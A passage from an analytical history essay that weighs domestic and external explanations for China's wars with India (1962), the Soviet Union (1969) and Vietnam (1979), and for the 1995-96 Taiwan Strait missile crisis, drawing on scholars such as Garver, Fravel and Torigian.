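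Lei's report came ten days after the decision in principle, and it may partly have supplied reasons for a choice Mao had already made. Garver notes that people facing a hard decision often pile up arguments for the option they prefer. The September discussion is more useful evidence because it came before the decision. In both cases the leaders explained Nehru's behaviour by China's weakness. This affected the scale of the attack, because they reasoned that small blows would not change Nehru's mind if he thought they were too weak to fight.

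They were partly right about Nehru. Indian leaders did assume that China would not go to war, and one Indian general thought a few shots would make the Chinese run away. But Garver attributes this confidence largely to Nehru and Menon's belief that war between major powers had become obsolete in the nuclear age and that world opinion would restrain an aggressor. Nehru and Menon might have believed this even if China had been prosperous.

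Domestic weakness also gave the leaders a reason to keep the war short. The staff officers who drew up the plan proposed a quick ceasefire and withdrawal, citing "practical difficulties associated with China's domestic situation". China's restraint in November was therefore partly due to the famine.

Fravel expects force to be most likely when a government faces other threats at the same time, but several of these had eased by October. The American assurance in Warsaw had removed the danger of a US-backed invasion from Taiwan, and Wang Bingnan, the ambassador who received it, later learned that it had played a "very big role" in Beijing's decision-making. An agreement on Laos in July made an attack from that direction less likely. On 14 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised to stand with China if war came, probably because he wanted Chinese support over the missiles he was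 secretly sending to Cuba. The threats in the spring may have made India look more dangerous, and their easing over the summer may then have made it safer to attack. This is plausible, but the theory is hard to disprove if a war can be explained both by other threats appearing and by their going away.

China's leaders did not describe the war as a way to calm the Chinese public. They accused Nehru of advancing partly to turn India's internal conflicts outward. In the October discussions that Garver describes, they also did not treat the party's hold on power as being at stake. Marshal Liu Bocheng, who led the group planning the campaign, warned that the result would affect the prestige of the army and the nation.

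### What Beijing thought India wanted in Tibet

Garver argues that China's leaders understood the forward policy fairly well but badly misread Nehru's aims in Tibet. In April 1959, a month after the uprising in Lhasa, Mao told the party's newspaper to attack "Indian expansionists" who wanted to seize Tibet. Zhou told diplomats from socialist countries that India hoped to turn Tibet into a buffer state under its influence. Lei listed the same charge first in his October 1962 report.

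India's record does not support the charge. In 1950 it refused to sponsor Tibet's appeal to the United Nations and turned down an American proposal to help Tibetans resist the Chinese army. It recognised Chinese ownership of Tibet in 1954. It also let food and fuel through to Tibet until mid-1959, and the Chinese garrison badly needed these supplies in the early years. Even after giving the Dalai Lama asylum, Nehru urged him not to speak of independence. Garver concludes that Nehru wanted real autonomy for Tibet under Chinese sovereignty and fewer Chinese troops near the Indian border.

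Garver explains the mistake with two ideas from psychology. In a fundamental attribution error, people explain someone's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. Mao attributed Nehru's sympathy for the Tibetans to his class and British education, and gave little weight to pressure from parliament and the press. In projection, people blame others for the results of their own actions. When Khrushchev told Mao in October 1959 that "the events in Tibet are your fault", Mao answered that they were Nehru's fault.

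Regime insecurity can also affect foreign policy through projection. The party claimed to be freeing Tibetans from serfdom, so it could not easily admit that many of them had rebelled against its rule. Blaming India for the revolt protected that claim, and the leaders seem to have believed that India was responsible. The revolt could therefore make India look like an enemy without anyone in Beijing planning a diversion.

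Chinese suspicion of India predated the revolt, however, and had some basis. The Hindu describes an internal diplomatic note from November 1950 in which Chinese officials already worried about India's long-term designs on Tibet. India had sent the Tibetan government small amounts of arms in 1949 and 1950. The CIA delivered about 250 tons of supplies to Tibetan rebels between 1957 and 1961, and Garver guesses that Nehru knew the outline of the operation and chose to ignore it.

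Garver thinks a more accurate view of Nehru might have led China to respond less harshly to the forward policy. But the road across Aksai Chin carried supplies for the Chinese army in Tibet. Giving up that land would have weakened China's hold on Tibet whatever Nehru intended, and any government in Beijing would probably have resisted India's demand for it. China's misreading of Nehru is a better explanation for the severity of its attack than for its refusal to give way.

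### Whiting on deterrence

Allen Whiting had earlier argued that China entered the Korean War reluctantly, and *The Chinese Calculus of Deterrence* (1975) made a similar case about India. As Garver summarises it, Whiting held that China fought largely because it believed India was taking its territory, and that it had first tried to stop India with warnings backed by military moves. In May the foreign ministry said that China would not "stand idly by". In July the *People's Daily* told India to pull back from the brink. In September Chinese soldiers surrounded Dhola but held their fire for twelve days. Whiting saw the pause after the October offensive as one more chance for India to change course.

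Whiting had to infer all this from public statements. The later Chinese accounts support much of his interpretation, which Fravel also endorses, but they do not confirm his reading of the pause. Garver found no evidence in these accounts that Chinese leaders meant the pause as a signal, or that they made a separate decision to launch the November offensive. He suspects that they had planned a war in stages from the start.

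China's warnings failed partly because its troops had fallen back from the first Indian posts, which gave Indian leaders some reason to treat later threats as bluff. To prevent a war, China had also ordered its troops not to shoot first, but according to Xu, some Indian units took this restraint for weakness.

Mao may well have wanted to punish Nehru from 1959 on, but there is little sign that he had chosen war by then. Scroll.in quotes Bruce Riedel, a former US official, as saying that Mao probably decided as early as 1959 to take firm action against Nehru. Mao told party officials in March of that year that China would settle accounts with India later. But he then approved the pullback, the offer of a territorial swap and months of orders to avoid bloodshed.

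### Mao's return to the front line

Another explanation is the struggle inside the party. In 1960 China's leaders had adopted a more pragmatic foreign policy, which included seeking border settlements and trying to avoid a split with Moscow. Niu (2005), in *1962*, argues that this policy gave way to a radical one in the early 1960s mainly because of the fight over how to judge the Great Leap Forward, rather than because of international difficulties. Mao had treated criticism of the Leap as an attack by the right, and officials had learned that it was safer to be too radical than too moderate.

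Some writers extend this argument to the war. Fair Observer points to a Central Committee meeting on 6 August 1962 at which Mao attacked "revisionists" and revived the idea of class struggle, and suggests that the war may have expressed his renewed authority. According to Indian Defence Review, the conflict would not have gone so far if the party had followed Wang Jiaxiang, a senior official who favoured a softer foreign policy. Georgia Tech's *Garver on a Second Sino-Indian War* (2012) goes further, attributing the war in great measure to "Mao's need to reassert his control over the party", which would make leader security his main motive.

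The dates give this explanation only limited support. Before 6 August, China had resumed patrols, stopped retreating, surrounded Indian posts and threatened retaliation in the party's newspaper. Mao had directed these steps himself. Garver thinks Mao had completely dominated foreign policy since at least 1959, so he did not need a comeback to take control of the dispute with India.

The decision to attack came after August, as the explanation requires. But India also became more assertive in those weeks. It publicly promised to clear the Dhola area, formed a new corps and again refused to talk. Either the change in Beijing or the change at the border could explain the timing.

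China's treatment of its other neighbours is a better test of whether Mao's return had made foreign policy generally harsher by October. If it had, the border talks with Mongolia, North Korea and Pakistan should have suffered, but they continued and produced settlements on generous terms. China also offered India talks in September and again in early October. Niu dates the fully radical foreign policy to several years later, shortly before the Cultural Revolution.

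Mao's attack on the moderates could still have discouraged anyone from arguing against the war. Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping, who had led the economic recovery, attended the Politburo meeting of 18 October, and the accounts that Garver uses record no objection from them. The accounts do not show whether they agreed with Mao or thought it unwise to oppose him two months after he had denounced revisionism. Garver declines to test whether Mao wanted the war to mobilise support for his farm policies.

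### Why Pakistan and Mongolia received land and India did not

China's leaders wanted peaceful and stable borders with all these neighbours. According to the army's official history, the war was meant to achieve this quickly in the west, and the treaties had the same purpose. In early October, Zhou told Mao that China had hoped India would settle in a friendly way, as Nepal, Burma and Mongolia had done, but that "Nehru has closed all roads".

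The table compares India in 1962 with two of the neighbours that received concessions.

| | Mongolia | Pakistan | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it bargain? | Yes. It had sought talks before China did. | Yes. It had sought talks before China did. | Only if China left Aksai Chin first. |
| Was it gaining disputed ground? | No | No | Yes, with 70 new posts |
| Did Beijing think it threatened Tibet? | No | No | Yes |

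India differs from the other two on all three points, so the table alone cannot show which mattered most, but China's earlier behaviour towards India helps to separate them. In 1960 China's leaders already believed that Nehru had designs on Tibet, yet they offered him a compromise. In March 1962 India refused to negotiate without a Chinese withdrawal, and China waited another seven months before it attacked. The main change over those months was that India kept adding border posts. The combination of lost territory and India's refusal to negotiate best explains why China chose war.

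Beijing's belief that Nehru wanted Tibet made both problems look worse. Nehru might have stopped after regaining some empty land if he had only wanted to satisfy his critics at home, but he would keep going if he wanted Tibet. Beijing's beliefs mattered more here than its neighbours' actions. According to Daily Excelsior's *Rethinking 1962*, most flights that supplied the Tibetan rebels took off from East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, but China blamed India and gave Pakistan a favourable border.

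China's policy towards the Soviet Union fits the same explanation. Beijing blamed Moscow for the flight from Xinjiang, a region almost as sensitive as Tibet, but the Soviet army was not setting up new posts on disputed land, and Chinese leaders decided to seek talks. The Soviet Union was also far too strong to attack without heavy losses. Against India, China had more troops and heavy weapons at the front and better roads behind it. That advantage made war practical but cannot explain it alone, because China was also much stronger than Nepal and Burma and had made concessions to both.

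Insecurity at home therefore made quiet borders more valuable, and the neighbour's conduct largely determined how China tried to get them. It is harder to judge whether a more secure government would also have attacked India, but two later crises on the same border provide some evidence. In September 1967, during the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, Indian troops built a fence and other defences at the Nathu La pass, and Chinese forces attacked them. The fighting killed 32 Chinese and 65 Indians. The standoff of 1986 and 1987, when China was calmer, ended without a war. Fravel would expect this pattern, although he calls his conclusions about 1967 tentative because the sources are limited. Domestic calm was also only one of several differences between 1962 and 1986.

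## The Soviet border in 1969 and the invasion of Vietnam in 1979

China ambushed Soviet border guards in March 1969, when the Cultural Revolution had left the party badly divided. It invaded Vietnam in February 1979, two months after Deng Xiaoping had become more powerful than Mao's chosen successor. Scholars who see domestic causes in these conflicts argue that Mao could use fighting abroad to reunite the party and that Deng could use it to take control of the army. They say little about popular revolt.

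### The ambush on Zhenbao Island

Zhenbao, which Russians call Damansky, is a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. It lies on the Chinese side of the main channel, so the understanding that negotiators reached in 1964 would probably have given it to China. Both countries sent patrols there when the river froze, and the patrols sometimes fought with fists and clubs. On the night of 1 March 1969 Chinese soldiers in white camouflage crossed the ice and hid on the island. The next morning a second Chinese party walked into view to draw the Soviet guards out, and the Chinese opened fire at close range. Thirty-one Soviet soldiers died. Soviet forces came back on 15 March with tanks, artillery and rocket launchers, and after that battle Mao told his commanders to stop.

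China and the Soviet Union each accused the other of shooting first. Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on the Chinese military, compared Russian and Chinese accounts in *Return to Zhenbao Island* (2001) and concluded that China had started the fight. It is harder to explain why China would attack a nuclear-armed neighbour whose army was much better equipped than its own.

Fravel treats the ambush as a response to China's weakening position in a territorial dispute. The Soviet Union had been reinforcing the border for several years and had stationed troops in Mongolia under a treaty signed in 1966. In August 1968 it invaded Czechoslovakia, and its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then claimed a right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger. Soviet patrols also became more aggressive. In January 1968 Soviet armoured vehicles killed four Chinese on Qiliqin, another island in the Ussuri. Fravel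 argues that China attacked to show that it would resist, before the Soviet Union could push it off the islands altogether, and that disorder at home made the Soviet pressure more alarming.

The Chinese historian Yang Kuisong argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Clash of 1969* (2000) that Mao mainly wanted to mobilise the country, because he was worried about where the Cultural Revolution was heading. Rival groups of radicals had fought each other in the streets, and the army was running much of the country. The party's Ninth Congress, its first in thirteen years, was due to open on 1 April. It was meant to declare the Cultural Revolution a success and name Lin Biao, the defence minister, as Mao's successor. An enemy on the border gave the delegates a reason to unite. Goldstein also gives weight to mobilisation around the congress.

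Several later events fit this account. The press publicised the clash within days, and crowds demonstrated across the country. In August 1958, by contrast, Mao had at first kept the shelling of Jinmen out of the newspapers. On 15 March 1969 Mao told colleagues that a formidable enemy was useful for mobilisation. Sun Yuguo, an officer who had fought on the island, addressed the congress. But Mao had also found domestic benefits in the Jinmen crisis after it began, and his remarks then were poor evidence of why he had started it.

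However, the military preparations began before the party decided, in October 1968, to hold the congress. By Yang's own account, in January 1968, just after the deaths on Qiliqin, the Central Military Commission told commanders in the north-east to prepare to hit back. The troops found no good opportunity that first winter. In January 1969 the military command in Heilongjiang province proposed an operation at Zhenbao, and the General Staff and the foreign ministry approved it on 19 February. Soviet pressure therefore explains why the army had a plan. The approaching congress may explain when leaders in Beijing approved it, but so may the weather, because soldiers could walk to the island only until the ice melted in spring.

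No available document records Mao explaining, before 2 March, why he wanted the attack. Historians also cannot tell whether he saw it as a local warning or expected a national crisis. The case that leaders acted to protect their own positions is weaker still. Nobody in the party could challenge Mao in early 1969, and although the publicity helped Lin and the army, there is no sign that Lin planned the clash to secure his promotion.

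### Nuclear threats and the return to talks

If Mao wanted a small conflict, he misjudged the Soviet response. Moscow proposed talks in the spring, but Beijing put them off, and fighting spread to other parts of the border. On 13 August Soviet troops attacked a Chinese patrol in Xinjiang and killed more than two dozen men. Five days later a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked an American diplomat how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Two weeks after the Xinjiang clash, Beijing ordered its border regions to prepare for war.

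On 11 September the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport, and the two agreed to reopen border negotiations. Four veteran marshals had advised Chinese leaders in July that a large Soviet invasion was unlikely, but the leaders still feared that Moscow would use the talks as cover for a surprise attack. In October senior officials left the capital and Lin put the armed forces on alert. Talks began on 20 October and continued for years without a settlement.

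China resumed negotiations because it feared a Soviet attack, not because of a change at home, where the party was still in turmoil in September 1969. Unlike in its bargains with Nepal and Burma, China conceded no land, and it gained time rather than help against a domestic enemy.

The war scare is also some evidence against mobilisation as the main cause. A leader who only needed an enemy for a party congress would have done better to choose a weaker one. But Mao may have expected Moscow not to retaliate, and his order to stop after 15 March suggests that he wanted to limit the fighting.

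### The road to war with Vietnam

Ten years later China attacked Vietnam, a former ally it had supported against France and the United States with aid that Beijing valued at $20 billion. Relations soured after the Vietnamese communists won control of the whole country in 1975. Hanoi moved closer to Moscow for aid, and in June 1978 it joined the Soviet trade bloc. That spring it had also begun bringing private trade in the south under state control, and ethnic Chinese fled across the northern border until Beijing closed it on 11 July, according to *The Sino-Vietnamese war (February 1979)* (2025).

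The first Chinese plans concerned the Vietnamese border. Zhang (2010), in *Deng Xiaoping and China's Decision to go to War with Vietnam*, reconstructs them from the memoirs of Chinese officers. Chinese officials counted 752 clashes in 1977 and 1,100 in 1978. In late August 1978, more than 200 Vietnamese soldiers occupied a ridge that China considered its own. The General Staff met in September and proposed destroying one Vietnamese regiment at an isolated border post. After reading intelligence that Vietnam might invade Cambodia, most of the officers at the meeting asked for a larger operation that would affect the whole of South-East Asia.

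On 3 November Vietnam signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union. Deng, a vice-chairman of the party and chief of the General Staff, was touring South-East Asia that month. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, asked him whether China would use force if Vietnam attacked Cambodia. Deng said at one point that China would punish Vietnam, and at another only that "it depends". On 23 November the General Staff drew up a plan to destroy one or two divisions in three to five days.

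Party leaders were meanwhile holding a work conference in Beijing from 10 November to 15 December. They were supposed to discuss farming and the economy, but on 12 November Chen Yun, a veteran economic planner, said that the party must first deal with the injustices of the Cultural Revolution, and the participants turned against the party chairman, Hua Guofeng, and his ally Wang Dongxing. The Third Plenum, a formal meeting of the Central Committee that ended on 22 December, made economic modernisation the party's main task and left Deng the strongest figure in the leadership, although Hua kept his titles.

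The Central Military Commission decided on a limited war on 7 December, while the work conference was still in session, and the next day it ordered two military regions to be ready by 10 January. Vietnam launched its full invasion of Cambodia, whose Khmer Rouge government was China's ally, on 25 December. The invasion came too late to have caused China's decision, but it made the war bigger. On 31 December Deng formally proposed the attack to an enlarged Politburo meeting. The meeting lengthened the planned operation by 15 to 20 days, raised the target to between three and five divisions, and added a thrust through Laos towards Dien Bien Phu, which commanders dropped in January.

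The army was not ready. Zhang Zhen, who ran its logistics, inspected the troops in January and was so appalled that he asked for a month's delay. Many soldiers had been doing farm work for years and had only a few weeks to practise shooting and throwing grenades.

### Deng in Washington

Deng used the delay to visit the United States, which had opened diplomatic relations with China on 1 January. He had been in a hurry to settle the terms. When he learned in mid-December that Washington meant to go on selling arms to Taiwan, he objected strongly but agreed to leave the matter for later. His foreign policy adviser Li Shenzhi later said that Deng saw an attack on a Soviet ally as a way to show Americans that China and the United States had the same interests.

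On 29 January 1979 Deng told President Jimmy Carter in the Oval Office that China would teach Vietnam a limited lesson. The next morning Carter read him a prepared statement calling an invasion "a serious mistake". He said the invasion might spread into a regional war and win sympathy for Vietnam. But Carter had also offered to share intelligence, and no American threatened to withhold trade or technology. Kelly (2024), in *Logics of War in the Era of Reform and Opening*, regards this as a missed chance to deter the war. Deng told party officials afterwards that he expected the Western powers to give China only a gentle scolding.

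Kelly may overrate the chance of dissuading Deng. He had already approved the war, moved the troops and told his colleagues what it was for, and people who worked with him recalled that he seldom changed his mind. However, he badly wanted technology transfers, and nobody tried threatening to cut them off.

The main danger in invading Vietnam was a Soviet attack from the north. The Chinese General Staff thought Moscow might strike at Beijing, send armed exiles into Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, or start border skirmishes. It also calculated that two-thirds of the 54 Soviet divisions near the frontier lacked men and equipment, and that the Soviet Union would need at least two weeks to respond. China expected to have finished by then. The weather also affected when to attack. Rain would hamper operations in Vietnam from about April, while much earlier in the winter Soviet troops could have crossed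 the frozen border rivers.

### Twenty-nine days of fighting

Chinese troops crossed into Vietnam on 17 February 1979. Zhang, in *China's 1979 War with Vietnam* (2005), puts the invasion force at more than 300,000 and says its plan to quickly encircle the town of Cao Bang soon broke down. The roads were bad, the maps were old, and local militia ambushed the columns. Chinese planners had counted on outnumbering the Vietnamese by eight to one, but around Cao Bang the militia reduced that advantage to about two to one. Infantrymen who had never trained with tanks tied themselves to the tanks with ropes to avoid falling off, and could not get free when the enemy opened fire.

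China took Cao Bang, Lao Cai and finally Lang Son, which guards the road to Hanoi. It announced its withdrawal on 5 March and completed it on 16 March. Zhang (2015), in *Deng Xiaoping and China's Invasion of Vietnam*, counts 29 days of war and adds that border clashes continued for more than a decade.

Nobody has established how many people died in the 1979 war. Vietnamese radio claimed at the time that Vietnam had killed or wounded 42,000 Chinese, and China later claimed 57,000 Vietnamese casualties. The Hoover Institution estimates about 30,000 dead on each side. *How China Wins* (Gin 2016), a US Army study, reports a figure from a retired Chinese officer who fought in the war and later taught it to staff officers.

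| Source of estimate | Chinese dead | Chinese wounded |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese sources cited by Zhang | 6,900 | about 15,000 |
| King Chen, political scientist | up to 25,000 | 37,000 |
| Hoover Institution | about 30,000 | about 35,000 |
| Officer interviewed by Gin | about 32,000 | no figure |

Hospital records partly support the lowest estimate. An internal army compilation lists 10,202 wounded men in hospitals on the eastern front, and unofficial Chinese sources give 5,074 wounded on the western front. Together these come close to the Chinese total. But both figures come from China, which had the most reason to play down its losses, and no comparable record supports the number of dead.

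The invasion did not force Vietnam out of Cambodia, where Vietnamese troops stayed until 1989. But it showed that the Soviet Union would not fight for its ally, and it forced Vietnam to keep a large army on its northern border for years. Deng's statements support Fravel's decision not to count the war as a territorial conflict. He told colleagues that the attack concerned South-East Asia and even the wider world more than the border, and a party circular of 14 February promised not to take an inch of Vietnamese soil. But the planning began over soldiers on a disputed ridge, so the theory of local decline may explain the first proposal even if it does not explain the war.

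### Five explanations

Scholars disagree about how much politics in Beijing influenced China's decision to invade Vietnam. Gerald Segal's *Defending China* (1985) holds that leadership politics played little part and that any disagreements at the top did not affect the fighting. King Chen's *China's War with Vietnam, 1979* (1987) describes a deeply divided Politburo, which Deng won over after long debates at the work conference. Andrew Scobell's *China's Use of Military Force* (2003) also finds civilian and military leaders divided, and treats the decision as part of the struggle to succeed Mao.

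Later evidence has weakened one part of King Chen's account. Zhang found that Indochina was not on the agenda of the work conference, and concluded that the leadership never held a serious debate like the one before the Korean War. Everyone present on 31 December, including Hua, apparently supported Deng's proposal. King Chen may still have been right that the leaders were divided, since several of the doubters seem to have objected outside the formal meetings.

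Zhang's own explanation combines the Soviet threat with economic reform. Deng still held Mao's view that the Soviet Union was the greatest danger to China, and he believed that Vietnam and the Soviet Union could threaten China from both sides. He wanted American capital and technology for his reforms, and fighting a Soviet ally would make China a more valuable partner. Anger also mattered, because many Chinese who had helped Vietnam in its earlier wars thought the Vietnamese were ungrateful. Deng swore about them in front of Lee.

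This explanation partly conflicts with the army's own estimates. If most Soviet divisions were under strength and could not attack quickly, the threat from the north was less urgent than Deng suggested. Chinese scholars have argued that the leadership exaggerated it. Deng may have worried more about the coming decade than about an immediate attack. He told senior officials in February that another world war was unavoidable, but that he hoped to put it off until at least the end of the century so that China could modernise first. He thought standing up to Moscow's allies would help delay it. This reasoning resembles the logic of preventive war, though on a much wider scale than a single territorial dispute.

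Kelly examines how the leaders reconciled an invasion with a programme that required peace. On the afternoon of 16 February, hours before the attack, Deng told the Central Committee that a short war would produce the stability China needed for growth. The party had lost much of its public support during the Cultural Revolution, and Deng hoped to regain it by making people better off. Anything that threatened growth could therefore look like a threat to the party as well as the country.

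This is the strongest link between the 1979 war and regime security, and it is credible partly because Deng's private remarks largely matched his public ones. But Kelly's evidence shows how Deng justified the war better than it shows why he chose it. The war was expensive and might have frightened off foreign investors, and the CIA afterwards judged it a major gamble that may have delayed modernisation. Other leaders who wanted growth feared the war would hinder it. Concern for reform gave Deng a stronger reason to keep the war short than to fight it.

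Deng said in the same speech that the conflict was an opportunity to unite people behind the party and its modernisation programme. Kelly connects this to Mao's habit of using foreign tension for domestic mobilisation. The timing fits, since the programme was only two months old, but the General Staff had begun planning in September, and Deng made the remark when the troops were already waiting at the border.

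### Deng and Hua Guofeng

The succession-struggle explanation depends on the kind of contest between Deng and Hua. Hua, Mao's chosen successor, became chairman of both the party and the Central Military Commission after Mao died in September 1976. That October he arrested the Gang of Four, the radical faction around Mao's widow. Deng, whom Mao had dismissed earlier in the year, returned to office in July 1977. In the usual account, Hua held to Mao's policies and tried to keep Deng out, and reformers then pushed Hua aside.

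In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, Torigian (2022) rejects most of this. Using party documents, memoirs and interviews, Torigian shows that Hua planned from early on to bring Deng back, supported opening the economy, and disagreed with Deng on few important policies. The invasion of Vietnam may be one exception, because Hua apparently had doubts about it at first. Hua consulted colleagues and accepted criticism. Deng had little interest in sharing power and won because of his prestige among the old revolutionaries, above all in the army.

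Control of the military was a source of tension between Deng and Hua well before the war. In March 1978 an explosion sank a Chinese destroyer and killed 134 people. Deng criticised the navy's political commissar, Su Zhenhua, and Su reportedly complained to Hua, who planned to inspect the fleet at Dalian. Su prepared 120 ships and 80 aircraft for the visit, but Luo Ruiqing, a senior general close to Deng, had the exercise stopped. When Su's widow later asked Hua about the incident, he denied that Su had come to complain and said that a chairman of the military commission had every right to visit the navy. Some Chinese historians nevertheless think the incident convinced Deng that Hua was building a following in the armed forces.

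Deng then used the army against Hua's allies. In May 1978 a newspaper article had argued that practice was the only test of truth, which implied that Mao's instructions could be wrong. Wang Dongxing, who oversaw propaganda, tried to stop the discussion. Deng took up the argument in a speech to the army's political officers in June, and the army's newspaper, which Wang did not control, published a long article supporting it. One party intellectual recalled people believing that "the gun had spoken", meaning that the army had taken a side.

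### Whether Deng fought to gain control of the army

Torigian offers three readings of the 1979 war. Deng may have had strategic reasons and gained politically as a side effect. He may have had both strategic and domestic reasons. Or he may have deliberately picked an issue on which his colleagues would disagree with him, to prove that the army would obey him anyway. One senior party historian is confident of the third reading. Other historians Torigian consulted think the evidence is inconclusive.

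Writers often claim without this caution that Deng went to war to gain control of the army. The Hoover Institution says the power struggle helped trigger the war, because Deng wanted to control the army and force Hua to give way. Gin writes that Deng used the war to consolidate his hold on the army and push through its modernisation.

Deng already had most of the control he supposedly fought the war to gain. At an army celebration in August 1977, weeks after his return to office, the crowd stood and applauded wildly when his portrait appeared. The party leadership called this a serious political incident, and staff officers mocked its reprimand. As chief of the General Staff, he could prepare the war through his own subordinates, and the military commission ordered the troops to get ready more than three weeks before the Politburo formally approved the attack. He then spent almost two weeks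 abroad shortly before the invasion, which would have been a strange risk if he doubted the army's loyalty.

Deng faced objections from senior soldiers. According to interviews by the historian Warren Sun, Xu Xiangqian and Nie Rongzhen, two of the four marshals who had assessed the Soviet threat in 1969, both spoke out against the war. A third, Ye Jianying, had argued in 1977 against continuing to quarrel with Vietnam, and missed the meeting of 31 December because he was in Shanghai. Zhang's sources say that Ye opposed the war because of a family member, while Sun heard that his position was ambiguous. Another historian in China said that General Su Yu also opposed the war. Most of this comes from interviews decades later, but on 16 March 1979 Deng admitted that the decision had been difficult and that many people in the party had worried about it.

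These objections make the third reading more plausible, since a war that several marshals disliked would show clearly who was in charge. Chen Yun's endorsement of the war is also suggestive, because he had long opposed anything that drained the budget. He assured Deng that the Soviet Union would not have time to mount a large response, and Torigian suspects he may have been helping Deng against Hua.

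In November 1978 Wang Dongxing and Su Zhenhua, two opponents Deng was trying to weaken, suggested sending Chinese troops or a naval force to Cambodia, according to a speech the following January by Geng Biao, the military commission's secretary-general. The leadership rejected the proposal. If Geng's account is accurate, both men also wanted to use force against Vietnam, and in a place where China would have had much more trouble supplying its soldiers. In that case, a war with Vietnam would have been a poor way to separate Deng's supporters from Hua's.

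A more modest version of the argument is that Deng used the war to restore discipline in the army. He told his colleagues that the army had not fought a war for thirty years and that nobody could be sure it was still good enough. The Cultural Revolution had also left its generals with bitter grudges. A meeting of senior officers that opened on 20 December broke down in mutual accusations, and Deng had to end it on 3 January without agreement. Zhang Sheng, a staff officer and the son of a leading general, later argued that the quarrels might have continued without the war, and that Deng probably used it to reassert control. The war may well have had that effect, but the order to prepare for it went out twelve days before the meeting opened.

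If Deng did fight to secure the army, the result disappointed him. By July 1979 he had received a report that a third of the people at the army's Political Academy opposed or did not understand the policies of the Third Plenum. Deng stepped up a campaign of political study throughout the armed forces, though people who knew the academy told Torigian that Deng had overreacted to minor grumbling. In November 1980 a temporary worker with a stolen gun walked into an artillery regiment near Tianjin and said he represented a new Central Committee. He told officers that people in the party wanted to overthrow Chairman Hua, and all but one of those who heard him declared their support for Hua. Deng called this a blatant counter-revolutionary incident.

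Hua had offered to resign three months earlier, and he formally lost both chairmanships in June 1981, more than two years after the war. The army's reorganisation in the early 1980s does not prove that the war gave Deng new power either. Zhang points out that the leadership was already considering those reforms before the invasion, and that the army's poor performance merely confirmed the need for them.

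Domestic politics therefore explains how China went to war better than it explains why. Deng had enough standing to override the doubts of older soldiers, and doing so probably raised his standing among the few hundred people who mattered. The strategic reasons he gave were enough to explain an attack of some kind, and the Soviet–Vietnamese treaty and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia would have worried Hua as well. But a more cautious chairman might have settled for the border operation that the General Staff first proposed.

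## The Taiwan Strait since 1995

The strait was mostly quiet for three decades after the American assurance of 1962. On 1 January 1979 the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing, and China stopped the ritual shelling of Jinmen and began to promote "peaceful unification". The calm ended in July 1995, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan.

### Taiwan and the party's legitimacy

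The Communist Party claims credit for reuniting a country that foreign powers and civil war had broken up. Taiwan is the largest exception. Most of its people are Han Chinese, and the party's defeated rivals ruled it for decades after 1949, so its separation leaves the civil war unfinished. Scobell (1999), in *Show of Force*, reports a deep-seated belief among army officers that they bear a special responsibility for unification, because the army planned to invade Taiwan in the early 1950s and then spent decades on the front line.

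China did not offer to give up any part of its claim to Taiwan in any of the six periods of unrest that Fravel identified, although it made territorial offers to other governments in five of them. Trading territory for help against rebels, as China did with Nepal and Kazakhstan, makes little sense with Taiwan. Taiwan has no border with Tibet or Xinjiang to close, and for decades its government was one of the party's internal enemies. A concession would also add to the leaders' troubles at home by giving their critics a powerful accusation to use against them.

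This finding is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from one unresolved dispute and Fravel counts only offers to divide land or drop a claim. Beijing has been flexible on lesser issues. Gunness and Saunders (2022) note in *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* that it offered in 1984 to let Taiwan keep its own armed forces after unification. In April 1993, less than four years after Tiananmen, semi-official envoys from the two sides held talks in Singapore, when Taiwanese trade and investment mattered a great deal to the mainland economy. Regime insecurity may have made Beijing more willing to talk, even though it conceded nothing on sovereignty.

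### The road to the missile tests

Taiwan became a democracy in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Its government lifted martial law and legalised opposition parties, including the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which favoured independence. Between 1989 and 1994 support for formal independence rose from 8 to 27 per cent. Lee Teng-hui, the Taiwan-born president from the Nationalist Party, campaigned for Taiwan to have a seat at the United Nations and travelled around South-East Asia playing golf with foreign leaders.

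Beijing thought US policy was moving the same way. Under its "one-China policy", Washington acknowledges the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it, and keeps only unofficial relations with Taipei. In 1992 George H. W. Bush sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, the largest arms package since 1979. In 1994 the Clinton administration relaxed its rules on contacts with Taiwanese officials.

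Jiang Zemin, who led the party but lacked Deng Xiaoping's prestige, offered Taiwan talks in January 1995. Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, replied in April that two sovereign entities governed the two sides, and that China must renounce force before any negotiation. By then, Washington lobbyists hired for $4.5 million by an institute that Lee's party funded were working to get him a visa to speak at Cornell University, where he had studied. The US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that such a visit would be inconsistent with unofficial relations with Taiwan. In May the Senate supported the visa by 97 votes to 1, the House of Representatives backed it unanimously, and President Clinton gave way and approved the visa. At Cornell in June, Lee spoke repeatedly of "the Republic of China on Taiwan".

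Beijing cancelled official visits, recalled its ambassador and demanded a new joint communiqué that would rule out further trips. From 21 July its army fired six missiles into waters roughly 150 kilometres from Taiwan, and in August at least 59 naval ships took part in live-fire exercises. Clinton told Jiang in a confidential letter that the United States opposed Taiwanese independence. Chinese officials answered that they wanted actions as well as words, but Jiang agreed to meet Clinton in New York in October.

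China then turned to Taiwan's elections. In November about 17,000 troops practised an amphibious landing, and in December the Nationalists only just kept their majority in the legislature. Chinese leaders took this result as a success, but they were less pleased with Washington's silence. American officials had deliberately played down the exercises because they thought China needed to vent its anger. Ross (2000), in *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation*, argues that Beijing mistook this restraint for indifference and decided that its next show of force had to be more alarming.

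Taiwan was due to hold its first direct presidential election on 23 March 1996. On 8 March China fired three missiles into zones less than 80 kilometres from the island's two busiest ports, and a fourth on 13 March. An estimated 150,000 troops took part in that month's exercises. The US defence secretary, William Perry, wanted to send an aircraft carrier and its escorts through the strait, but colleagues persuaded him to keep the ships farther from China's coastal weapons. One carrier group moved to the waters east of Taiwan. A second left the Persian Gulf under orders to sail slowly and never came near the island. President Lee Teng-hui won comfortably, and the Democratic Progressive Party's candidate did badly.

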